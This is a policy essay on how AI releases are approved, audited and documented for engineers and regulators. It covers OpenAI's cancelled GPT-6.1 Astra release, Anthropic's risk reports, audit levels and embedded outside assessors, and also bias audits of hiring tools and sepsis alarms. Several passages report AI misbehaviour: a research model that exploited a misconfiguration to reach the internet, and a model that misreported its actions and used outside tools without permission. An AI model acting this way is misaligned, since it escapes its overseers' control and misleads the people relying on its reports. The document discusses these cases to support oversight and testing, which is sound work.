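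The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run. thezvi would also like the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that veto power isn't limited to one level of management. More approvers help only if they look at different things. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If all three read the same two-page summary, the figure may stay close to 50%.

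OpenAI soon had to make a decision of this kind. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Findings like these should prompt the approver to review whatever she signed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI said its new processes included safety cases, but this is the company's own account.

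#### The release that OpenAI stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of test results blocking a launch. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned release in late September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, that the model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to push ahead without permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. In November, it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

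This shows that OpenAI can refuse a release, but not how it would behave if refusing were expensive. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new model to sell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Jain also compared the model with its predecessor, which is a useful test but a weaker safeguard than a fixed threshold, because a fault in the first version can survive every review if each version only has to match the last.

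#### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has made its commitments more flexible. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger its models pose and its measures to reduce that danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

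A sign-off record should distinguish between "the risk meets our criteria" and "the risk doesn't meet our criteria, but we are going ahead because of a competitor". There is an argument for going ahead in the second case, because a pause by one careful company may achieve little if a less careful one carries on. But a competitor's progress doesn't make a model any safer, so an approver who accepts the second statement is accepting a larger residual risk, and the record she signs should state this.

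Anthropic has already had an outside group, METR, check a report of this kind. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR used written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions to review Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR could then judge where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, although it relied mostly on Anthropic's answers and didn't inspect the sensitive evidence itself.

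### What independence adds

People who built a system tend to know its weaknesses best, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. Internal audit gives the checking to people who work outside the product and safety teams and report directly to the board. In their study of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues propose three levels of audit for frontier developers:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the evidence ages | What they can miss |
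|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and how reliably filters block harmful output | Fast, as models change and attackers find new tricks | Whether someone could steal the weights |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | At a medium rate | How often the model would cause trouble without these controls |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and the power to escalate or override | Slowly | Whether the technical controls work |

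Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on judgement and didn't measure how fast any evidence aged. The rating for governance looks doubtful for frontier developers, since in 2026 Anthropic replaced its main safety policy and OpenAI began rewriting its own. Gomez and colleagues also rate evidence from all three levels combined as slow to age, because controls at one level can make up for a weakness at another. That works when the levels can compensate for each other, but the coding agent's safety case needs every piece of its evidence, so it is out of date as soon as its fastest-ageing piece is.

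Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would leave roughly three releases unexamined. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing governance yearly, checking model evidence more often when the risk is high, and monitoring logs and access controls automatically.

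Auditing governance alone takes little work but can mislead. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it hadn't fixed known vulnerabilities. Similarly, the coding company could have an excellent approval policy but a permission system that doesn't work.

To avoid this, auditors need to compare documents with what people did. Gomez and colleagues list evidence from every stage of a model's life, each with a test that an auditor could carry out. These seem the most relevant to a release:

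| Evidence | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| The safety framework | Whether it has ever stopped or substantially changed a release |
| The limits on acceptable risk | Whether actual decisions stayed within them |
| Change logs for training code and settings | Whether anyone made unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| Unedited reports from people who attacked the model | Whether the fixes dealt with the cause or only with the prompts the attackers used |
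| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the capability out |
| Incident reports | Whether incidents led to changes in the model, safeguards or policy |

Checking whether the framework has ever changed a decision is probably the quickest way to spot sign-off that is only a formality. If it has changed none in twenty releases, the approver may not really be able to refuse. Teams may also be withdrawing weak proposals before she sees them, so the auditor should ask for those too.

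Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from the technical teams may check controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a waiting period. Outside specialists can help, but independence doesn't guarantee a careful review: the Nimrod's adviser was independent and hadn't read the reports. A small company can't afford an audit department, but it could ask an engineer from another product to choose five entries in the sign-off record, trace each one back to the transcripts or logs, and report what she finds to someone other than the head of the launch.

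## What do engineers and policy readers each need from the same evidence?

An engineer can check the evidence for an entry in the sign-off record by tracing it back to its transcripts, but a regulator usually can't. If the coding agent has deleted a customer's orders, the engineer looks for the cause, while the regulator decides whether the company may keep selling the agent and with what limits. The regulator needs to know what the company claimed, which threshold it had set, who checked the result, how the agent compares with similar systems and what remains unknown.

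### What each reader asks for

The evidence about these needs comes from small groups. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, interviewed 12 people from nine organisations about how they use evaluation results. Nearly all the technical interviewees, and most of the policy ones, asked whether someone else could rerun a test. All the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a result, and they were the main ones to ask whether the documentation was complete enough to interpret it. Both groups worried about comparing scores from different set-ups. So the two groups seem to differ more in how much detail they can use than in what they ask about.

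Evaluation Cards, the software that came out of this work, shows the same record in two ways. If an evaluator hasn't published the test settings, the research view lists each missing field, while the summary view displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary view also includes a short note on what the test measures, its main weakness and its intended use.

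Reuel and colleagues found their interviewees through their own networks, and acknowledge that they may have missed critical views. They class five of the 12 as policy interviewees, but three of those also do technical work. The other two are a policy assistant in European government and the policy head of a non-profit. Judging by the role descriptions, nobody in the sample was responsible for permitting or banning a system.

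An earlier case study shows how much needs vary by role. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, interviewed 16 people at one healthcare AI organisation that was trying out FactSheets, a form of model documentation from IBM. Ten of them were readers of the documents. They gave the FactSheets high marks, but most could still name something missing:

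| Reader's role | What the reader still wanted |
|---|---|
| Regulatory | Known risks, what the company had done about them, and the process the model would replace |
| Data scientist | Past test results, customer feedback and ways to improve the model |
| Business analyst | What counts as a good or bad score |
| Researcher | Where the data came from, how the team cleaned it and its limits |

Each row is one person's view, and the three researchers had helped devise the method they were testing. Still, a regulator would probably make the same request as the business analyst, because a score of 0.83 is hard to act on without a threshold. Evaluation Cards are designed to leave out any judgement on whether a score is good enough, since that depends on how the system is used. A policy reader therefore needs the sign-off criteria next to the result.

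### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues also applied their cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They looked for a few settings an engineer would need to rerun a test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In 180 cases where the developer and an outside group had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outside groups had filled in about 17% of the basic fields, and the developers had filled in none.

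Policy readers would struggle to compare systems using these results. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit. Three organisations' figures for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. If the threshold were 90%, the model would pass or fail depending on whose figure the approver used.

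Some of these gaps may come from how the project collected its data. Its software matched benchmark names correctly in only 77% of a checked sample, so it may sometimes have compared two different tests. Evaluators may also have published settings that the project missed.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published from 2023 to early 2025, for how fully each one explained the circumstances of the test. Seven reports stated what access or resources the evaluators had. Three covered matters such as how the organisation chose the evaluators or what conflicts of interest they had, mostly for people hired to provide a human score for comparison. None stated what would make its results out of date. These reports are now old, and the scores measure only disclosure, not the quality of the testing.

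The circumstances of an evaluation can matter as much as its result. A policy reader would probably trust SecureBio's assessment of Astra less after learning how little time the group had. An audit card is a checklist that would record this time, along with the version tested, any parts left out, the evaluators' access, their links to the developer, and the changes that would require a new test.

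Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and concluded that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Two interviewees said that policymakers tend to read the reports only at a high level. The interviewees mostly worked on evaluations, standards or policy research, so their account of how policymakers read the reports is largely second-hand.

### Why a writing rule isn't enough

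A company could order its engineers to write clearly for policy readers. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on 194 graduate students, most of whom had some experience in software or data science. The students had to follow written rules when explaining an AI tool that screens for diabetic eye disease.

In the first experiment, 124 students received rules that varied in length and stated purpose, and their marks didn't depend on following them. The variations had little effect. In the second, 70 students all received the detailed rules, lost marks for ignoring them, and wrote one explanation for nurses and another for patients. Compliance rose for most of the rules, though only 20% of the students explained what personal data the tool used.

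Across both experiments, the researchers judged that 88% of the explanations would probably make no sense to a reader without machine-learning expertise. One student printed the numerical values for the top row of pixels in an eye scan. Only four of the explanations for patients met the required reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old. Stricter marking did lead students to pay more attention to how people would use the tool.

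This is indirect evidence about regulators, who generally know more than patients. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves, without testing them on nurses or patients. But engineers writing for a regulator could easily make the same mistake and describe the model instead of the decision. They may not notice the mistake, since many students in the first experiment claimed to have followed rules they had plainly broken.

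In the FactSheets study, one team member skipped asking readers what they needed, and the team then had to rewrite much of the document. To avoid this, the coding company could spend half an hour with a compliance officer before anyone drafts the summary. It could then ask her to explain the finished page to the engineers. If she can't name the threshold or the biggest gap in the testing, the page needs more work.

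### One result, written twice

Take the coding agent's 300 clean runs. A version for an engineer might read as follows (all the details are invented):

> Test report 31 covers tests of agent 4.2 from 16 to 27 March, with instruction set 17, permission rules 8 and network access on. We chose 300 different clean-up tasks at random from customers' requests, excluding old Windows servers. The agent attempted each task once on a sealed copy of the server, at temperature 1.0 and with a time limit of eight hours. A run fails if the agent issues a command that would destroy data the customer needs, even if the permission system blocks it. None of the 300 runs failed, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The agent gave up early in 11 runs, which we counted as clean. Folder 31 holds the transcripts, the grader and a script that repeats the test.

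The version for a regulator uses the same test but answers different questions:

> We claim that agent 4.2 rarely tries to destroy data that a customer needs. On 2 March, before testing, we set a threshold of no attempts in 300 tasks, and the agent met it. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At 200,000 tasks a year, the permission system and the customers' backups would then have to deal with 2,000 attempts. An engineer from another product checked 30 of the runs, but nobody outside the company has checked any. The previous version made two attempts in 300 tasks, but that difference is too small to show that this one is better. We know of no comparable figure from another company. We haven't tested old Windows servers or tasks longer than eight hours. The result expires on 30 September, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change.

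The 11 runs in which the agent gave up appear only in the engineer's version. Excluding them would leave 289 runs and barely change the upper bound. If the agent had given up in 110 runs, excluding those would leave only 190 and raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the regulator would need to know. A reasonable rule is to include a technical detail in the policy summary if it could change the decision.

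The fall from two destructive commands in the previous version to zero in the new one is too little evidence for a marketing claim that the company has "eliminated" them. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, both failures would still occur in the older version's runs about one time in four.

Reruns can cause a similar misunderstanding. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.3%, a new set of 300 runs would have no failures only about 41% of the time. If an outside tester repeats the test and sees one failure, a regulator may suspect that the company hid something. An engineer would probably combine the results, since one failure in 600 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.8%, slightly lower than the bound from the first 300 runs. Both reactions are understandable, because the new runs missed the threshold but the overall estimate improved. The company can avoid an argument by stating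 in the criteria, before testing, how it will treat a failure in a rerun.

### One record behind both versions

If different people maintain the two summaries, they will eventually contradict each other. An engineer might find a fault in the grader and correct report 31, while the regulator's page still shows the old figure. Participants in the FactSheets study liked having one authoritative document partly because their earlier documents had sometimes conflicted. Piorkowski and colleagues expect good documentation to have a top level that suits almost everyone, with more specialised detail underneath.

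A shared index can do this for a release. For the coding agent, it might have four rows:

| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Version tested | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent issues a destructive command in under 1% of clean-up tasks | Report 31, 300 transcripts | Head of evaluation | Agent 4.2, instruction set 17 | 27 March |
| 2. The permission system misses under 1% of destructive commands | Report 34, 300 test commands | Security engineer | Permission rules 8 | 27 March |
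| 3. Under 1% of backups fail to restore | Restore log, 300 backups | Infrastructure lead | Backup tool 2.6 | 20 March |
| 4. The agent can't reach the backups | Report 36, attempted break-ins | Security engineer | Agent 4.2, backup tool 2.6 | 25 March |

Each sentence in either summary gives the number of the claim behind it. A regulator can stop at the claim or ask for the evidence, while an engineer can go straight to the transcripts. Evaluation Cards use a similar structure for benchmarks. A reader can trace a statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to the specific problem set, the scoring method and the organisation that reported the result.

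The index also shows what to retest after a change and whose job it is. If the company moves to agent 4.3, the release tool can find the claims whose evidence comes from agent 4.2 and block the launch until their owners update them.

Building an index like this shouldn't take long if the evidence already exists. Members of the FactSheets team each spent between 6 and 24 hours on a fuller document, much of it in meetings and searching for scattered files. However, a complete index can still point to poor tests. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as if it proved that an evaluation was good. For example, Report 34 might contain 300 commands that no agent would ever write, and a reader would have to open the report to find out.

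### What to show, and to whom

The company can't safely publish everything in the index. Report 34 would help an attacker work out which commands the permission system fails to recognise. If the 300 clean-up tasks became public, later models might learn them in training, which would spoil the test. The transcripts may contain customers' passwords, and competitors could learn from the instruction set. But if the company publishes only its conclusions, readers can't check them.

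One compromise is to publish each claim with its threshold, version and date, along with a fingerprint of the evidence file. A regulator who gets the file after an accident can then check whether it is the same file the company had at release.

Another approach is to write a confidential report and a public one, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. The public probably learned more this way than it would have from the companies alone, but a careful reader would want to know what the companies had refused to disclose.

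#### AI Assurance Levels

A policy reader who can't see the evidence needs to know how much of it the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The auditor's access to non-public information should grow with the level. Depending on the audit, that information could include model internals, training processes, compute use, governance records and staff interviews.

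| Level | What the auditor can check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system's properties, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and more of the company's overall risk, with less reliance on its statements | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
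| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For the coding agent, an AAL-1 auditor might read report 31 and send the company questions about it. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the transcripts, interview the engineers and look at releases the company decided against. The level describes only how thorough the check was. A system with two serious problems found under AAL-2 isn't safer than one with no known problems under AAL-1, but the regulator knows more about the AAL-2 system.

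Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Some of the researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would gain work from the proposal. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but an audit card would disclose this kind of interest.

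### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI was already using outside testers. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice to the launch of GPT-4. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Altman went further, and in September 2026 he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase:

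| Organisation | What it will assess |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI's monitoring works |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after their main training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix problems |

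According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors can receive saved copies of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each assessment needs. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. OpenAI says this evidence will help assessors find failures it hadn't anticipated. It also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

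Apollo's part is the clearest example of evidence that serves both readers. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Policy readers can follow these claims without knowing how Apollo tests them, while engineers can examine the methods in the two reports Apollo plans to publish.

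OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

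Critics argue that this falls well short of what an employee can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessments have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging tool.

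Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks all four organisations are good choices, but he agrees that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for its findings, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Its work may be valuable to engineers but give a regulator little independent assurance.

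OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally.

Some of the restrictions are defensible. A remark over lunch may be wrong, so it makes sense to confirm it before publication, and internal messages contain personal information and trade secrets. But conversations matter, because the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in couldn't show why staff let the run continue after the June alert. An assessor who can read the source code but can't freely ask people about such decisions will have better evidence about the models than about the company.

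Nobody seems to have assigned these assessments an AAL. Their access to code and training data looks closer to AAL-2, but their narrow scopes look closer to AAL-1. When the reports appear, policy readers should look first for the statements about redactions and unconfirmed information, which will show where OpenAI's limits affected the findings.

### Which reader to serve first

A team with a day left before its release decision may have time to write only one version, either for engineers or for policy readers. No study compares the results of the two choices, so the team has to rely on reasoning to decide which to write first.

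One reason to meet the engineer's needs first is that a team can write a policy summary from a good technical record but can't reconstruct the record from a summary. If nobody saved the sampling temperature or the grader's version in March, a later rerun may give a different result and nobody will know why. The policy reader also depends on the technical record, because the regulator's version of report 31 is of little use if an independent engineer can't check it.

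The argument for favoring the policy reader is that she usually makes the decision. If she misunderstands the evidence, she can approve a bad release even when the technical record is perfect. OpenAI's leaders, who hadn't grasped how important the agents' message channel was, might have gained more from one clear page than from another thousand transcripts. Engineers on the project can also ask each other about anything missing, at least for a while, but a board member may have only the page she was given.

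The choice mostly depends on whether the test harness has already saved the technical details. If it has, the team should spend its day on the policy summary, because engineers can work from untidy raw files. If it hasn't, the team should first record the versions, settings and transcripts while it still can, even if that delays the decision. Instrumenting the harness before the first test run avoids this choice, because the team can then spend its writing time on the policy reader.

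## What comes first when harm is spread over many decisions?

When the coding agent deletes a customer's orders, an engineer and a regulator can both start investigating from that event. The hiring screener may do serious harm without any such event. If it rejects a woman who applied for an accounting job, her application may have been weak, and nothing in her file shows whether a man with the same application would have passed. Similarly, one missed sepsis case doesn't show that an alarm misses too many, because every alarm misses some.

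Someone has to compare many cases to see this kind of harm, so the first record to build is a log that links each output to what happened later and, where the law allows, to the person's group. An evaluation on the people the system will serve comes next. Like the earlier rankings, this order comes from reasoning. The evaluation needs the same linked data, and the earlier arithmetic showed that logs are worth most when harm builds up gradually and someone will stop it.

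### What the log has to join

| Part of the log | Hiring screener | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the system handled | Every applicant | Every patient on the ward, including those it never flagged |
| Output | Score, cut-off in force, model version | Every score, including those too low to page a nurse |
| What people did next | Interview, offer or rejection | Time of the nurse's visit, tests and antibiotics ordered |
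| Later outcome | Performance in the job | Whether the patient developed sepsis, and when |
| Group | Sex and ethnic group, stored separately | Sex, age and ethnic group, from the patient's record |

The first row is easy to overlook, but a record of alarms alone leaves out the missed cases.

The screener's log will always have a gap in the outcome row, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. If the screener rejects good candidates, the vendor can't detect this from the performance of the people who got through. A partial remedy is to send a recruiter 1 in 20 of the applications the screener would reject, without the score. This takes recruiters' time, and the recruiter may be biased too, but it gives the vendor some evidence about applicants it would otherwise learn nothing more about.

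### How long the hiring log has to run

Selection rates are available much sooner than data on job performance. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one sex or ethnic group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact (regulations quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, so breaking it doesn't settle a case.

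Suppose the screener passes 20% of men and 14% of women. The ratio is 0.14/0.20 = 0.70, which is below 0.8. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would divide it by its standard error:

z = (0.20 − 0.14) / √(0.17 × 0.83 × 2/n)

Here 0.17 is the average of the two rates and n is the number of applicants in each group. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

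| Applicants per group | z for rates of 20% and 14% | Chance of detecting a true gap of this size | Chance that a fair screener breaks the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 20% | nearly 50% |
| 300 | 2.0 | 50% | 22% |
| 610 | 2.8 | 80% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 95% | 2% |

The last column describes a screener that passes 17% of both groups. With 100 applicants per group, neither method is reliable. The four-fifths rule would flag a fair screener almost half the time, and the significance test would miss a real gap four times out of five. If an employer reports "no significant difference" after its first 200 applicants, that is very weak evidence that its screener is fair.

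About 610 applicants per group give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which is a common target. An employer that gets 25 men and 25 women a week would need about 24 weeks to reach that number. By then, the screener would have rejected about 37 more women than if it had rejected women at the same rate as men. If the employer deletes its logs after six months, it will start losing data at about the time it has enough to judge.

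Collecting enough applicants takes far longer for small groups. The employer needs about 340 people from the group, so if the group makes up 5% of applicants, it needs 6,800 applicants in total. At 50 applicants a week, that would take more than two and a half years.

The vendor could collect enough data within a day by pooling records from several hundred employers. But pooling can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine pass 20% of each group, while the tenth has set a different cut-off and passes 20% of men and 10% of women. The pooled rates are 20% for men and 19% for women, a ratio of 0.95, although the tenth employer's ratio is 0.50. The vendor should therefore use pooled data to check the model, and each employer should check its own cut-off.

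A better way to shorten the wait is to run the screener on last year's applications before release. The employer can then compare selection rates for men and women without rejecting anyone, if it kept those applications and knows the applicants' sex. The log should come first because this evaluation depends on such records. Next year's applicants may differ from last year's, so the employer still has to log live decisions.

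### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns of sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Several teams outside the company then tested it on their own patients. They usually reported the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.83.

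Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the poor results. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and its developers had compared its predictions with non-clinical outcome labels. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by detecting treatment that has begun, but such an alarm would be of little use to the hospital.

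Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Each system had switched its alarms to the new version but kept calculating the old version's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

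Even so, it missed many patients and raised many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, which had 1,345 cases among 32,642 visits, it therefore flagged about 800 cases, missed about 540 and flagged over 5,000 patients who didn't have sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and its paging system would have shown only a drop in alarms.

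The 60% catch rate also leaves out some patients. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the catch rate to about 42%. An alarm might not have helped them much, since they were already ill within an hour of evaluation. But a clinical lead who approves the alarm should know whether the catch rate she is given includes them.

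#### Running the alarm silently first

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, before deciding whether to use it. For five and a half months in 2024, the software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. This is probably the best way to build the first record in a case like this, because the hospital gets a log linked to patient outcomes without relying on an untested alarm.

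A silent run also gives cleaner data. Once an alarm is live, a nurse may treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, and the log will then record a useful alarm as false.

Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC depended on which definition of sepsis the researchers used. Three established definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The definition therefore belongs in the criteria that the approver sets beforehand.

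The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition that gave an AUROC of 0.89 overall, the AUROC for patients admitted from the emergency department was 0.75. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alarm for its wards. Using only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, also lowered the result to 0.75. So part of the model's apparent accuracy still came from information that appeared after clinicians had started to worry.

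Hospitals face the same wait as employers. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of cases caught. Michigan had that many in roughly five weeks. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases between them over the whole period, so they would need about 20 months even if they pooled their data. Relying on a larger hospital's result in the meantime is risky because sites differ. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* concludes that Epic's models did worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in the company's own figures, and that hospitals need to validate them locally.

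### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. To show patterns in hiring, the audit reports selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers don't have to act on the results, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes.

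For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that an employer is breaking the law or that it has no tool to audit.

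Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, possibly because employers withheld the bad audits. Several auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to do this, since a published ratio of 0.70 could help someone sue. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 may weaken that incentive. It allows evidence of anti-bias testing to count in discrimination claims, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

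Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City staff found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

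The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. That will help, but complaints are a poor way to find this kind of harm, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. The city's newer plans look more promising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists that the department announced in September 2026 to help it build cases. If employers have kept the data, the division's staff could look for patterns that no single applicant can see.

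### Can a required audit work without required logs?

DLA Piper lists the audit, the published summary and the notice to candidates as the three core duties under Local Law 144, but not keeping a log. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave auditors to work out how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect, and let them exclude some periods of past data if they disclose this.

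Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of these audits, published up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and several had more applicants with missing information than without. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little real data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits did not measure the scores the hiring tool gives. Employers could also rely on pooled data that included few or none of their own applicants.

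Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women state their sex, and an employer's screener passes 20% of each group, for a ratio of 1.0. Another 300 applicants don't state theirs. If all 300 were women and the screener rejected them all, the true pass rate for women would be 200/1,300, or 15.4%, and the ratio would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group at a time. Under the milder assumption that their sex and race followed the same distribution as everyone else's, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

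An audit can probably work without a logging rule if the employer keeps complete records. The New York audits suggest that many employers don't, or at least that their auditors don't get them. Requiring every covered employer to save each application, score, cut-off and decision would make audits much more informative and let a regulator recalculate the ratios.

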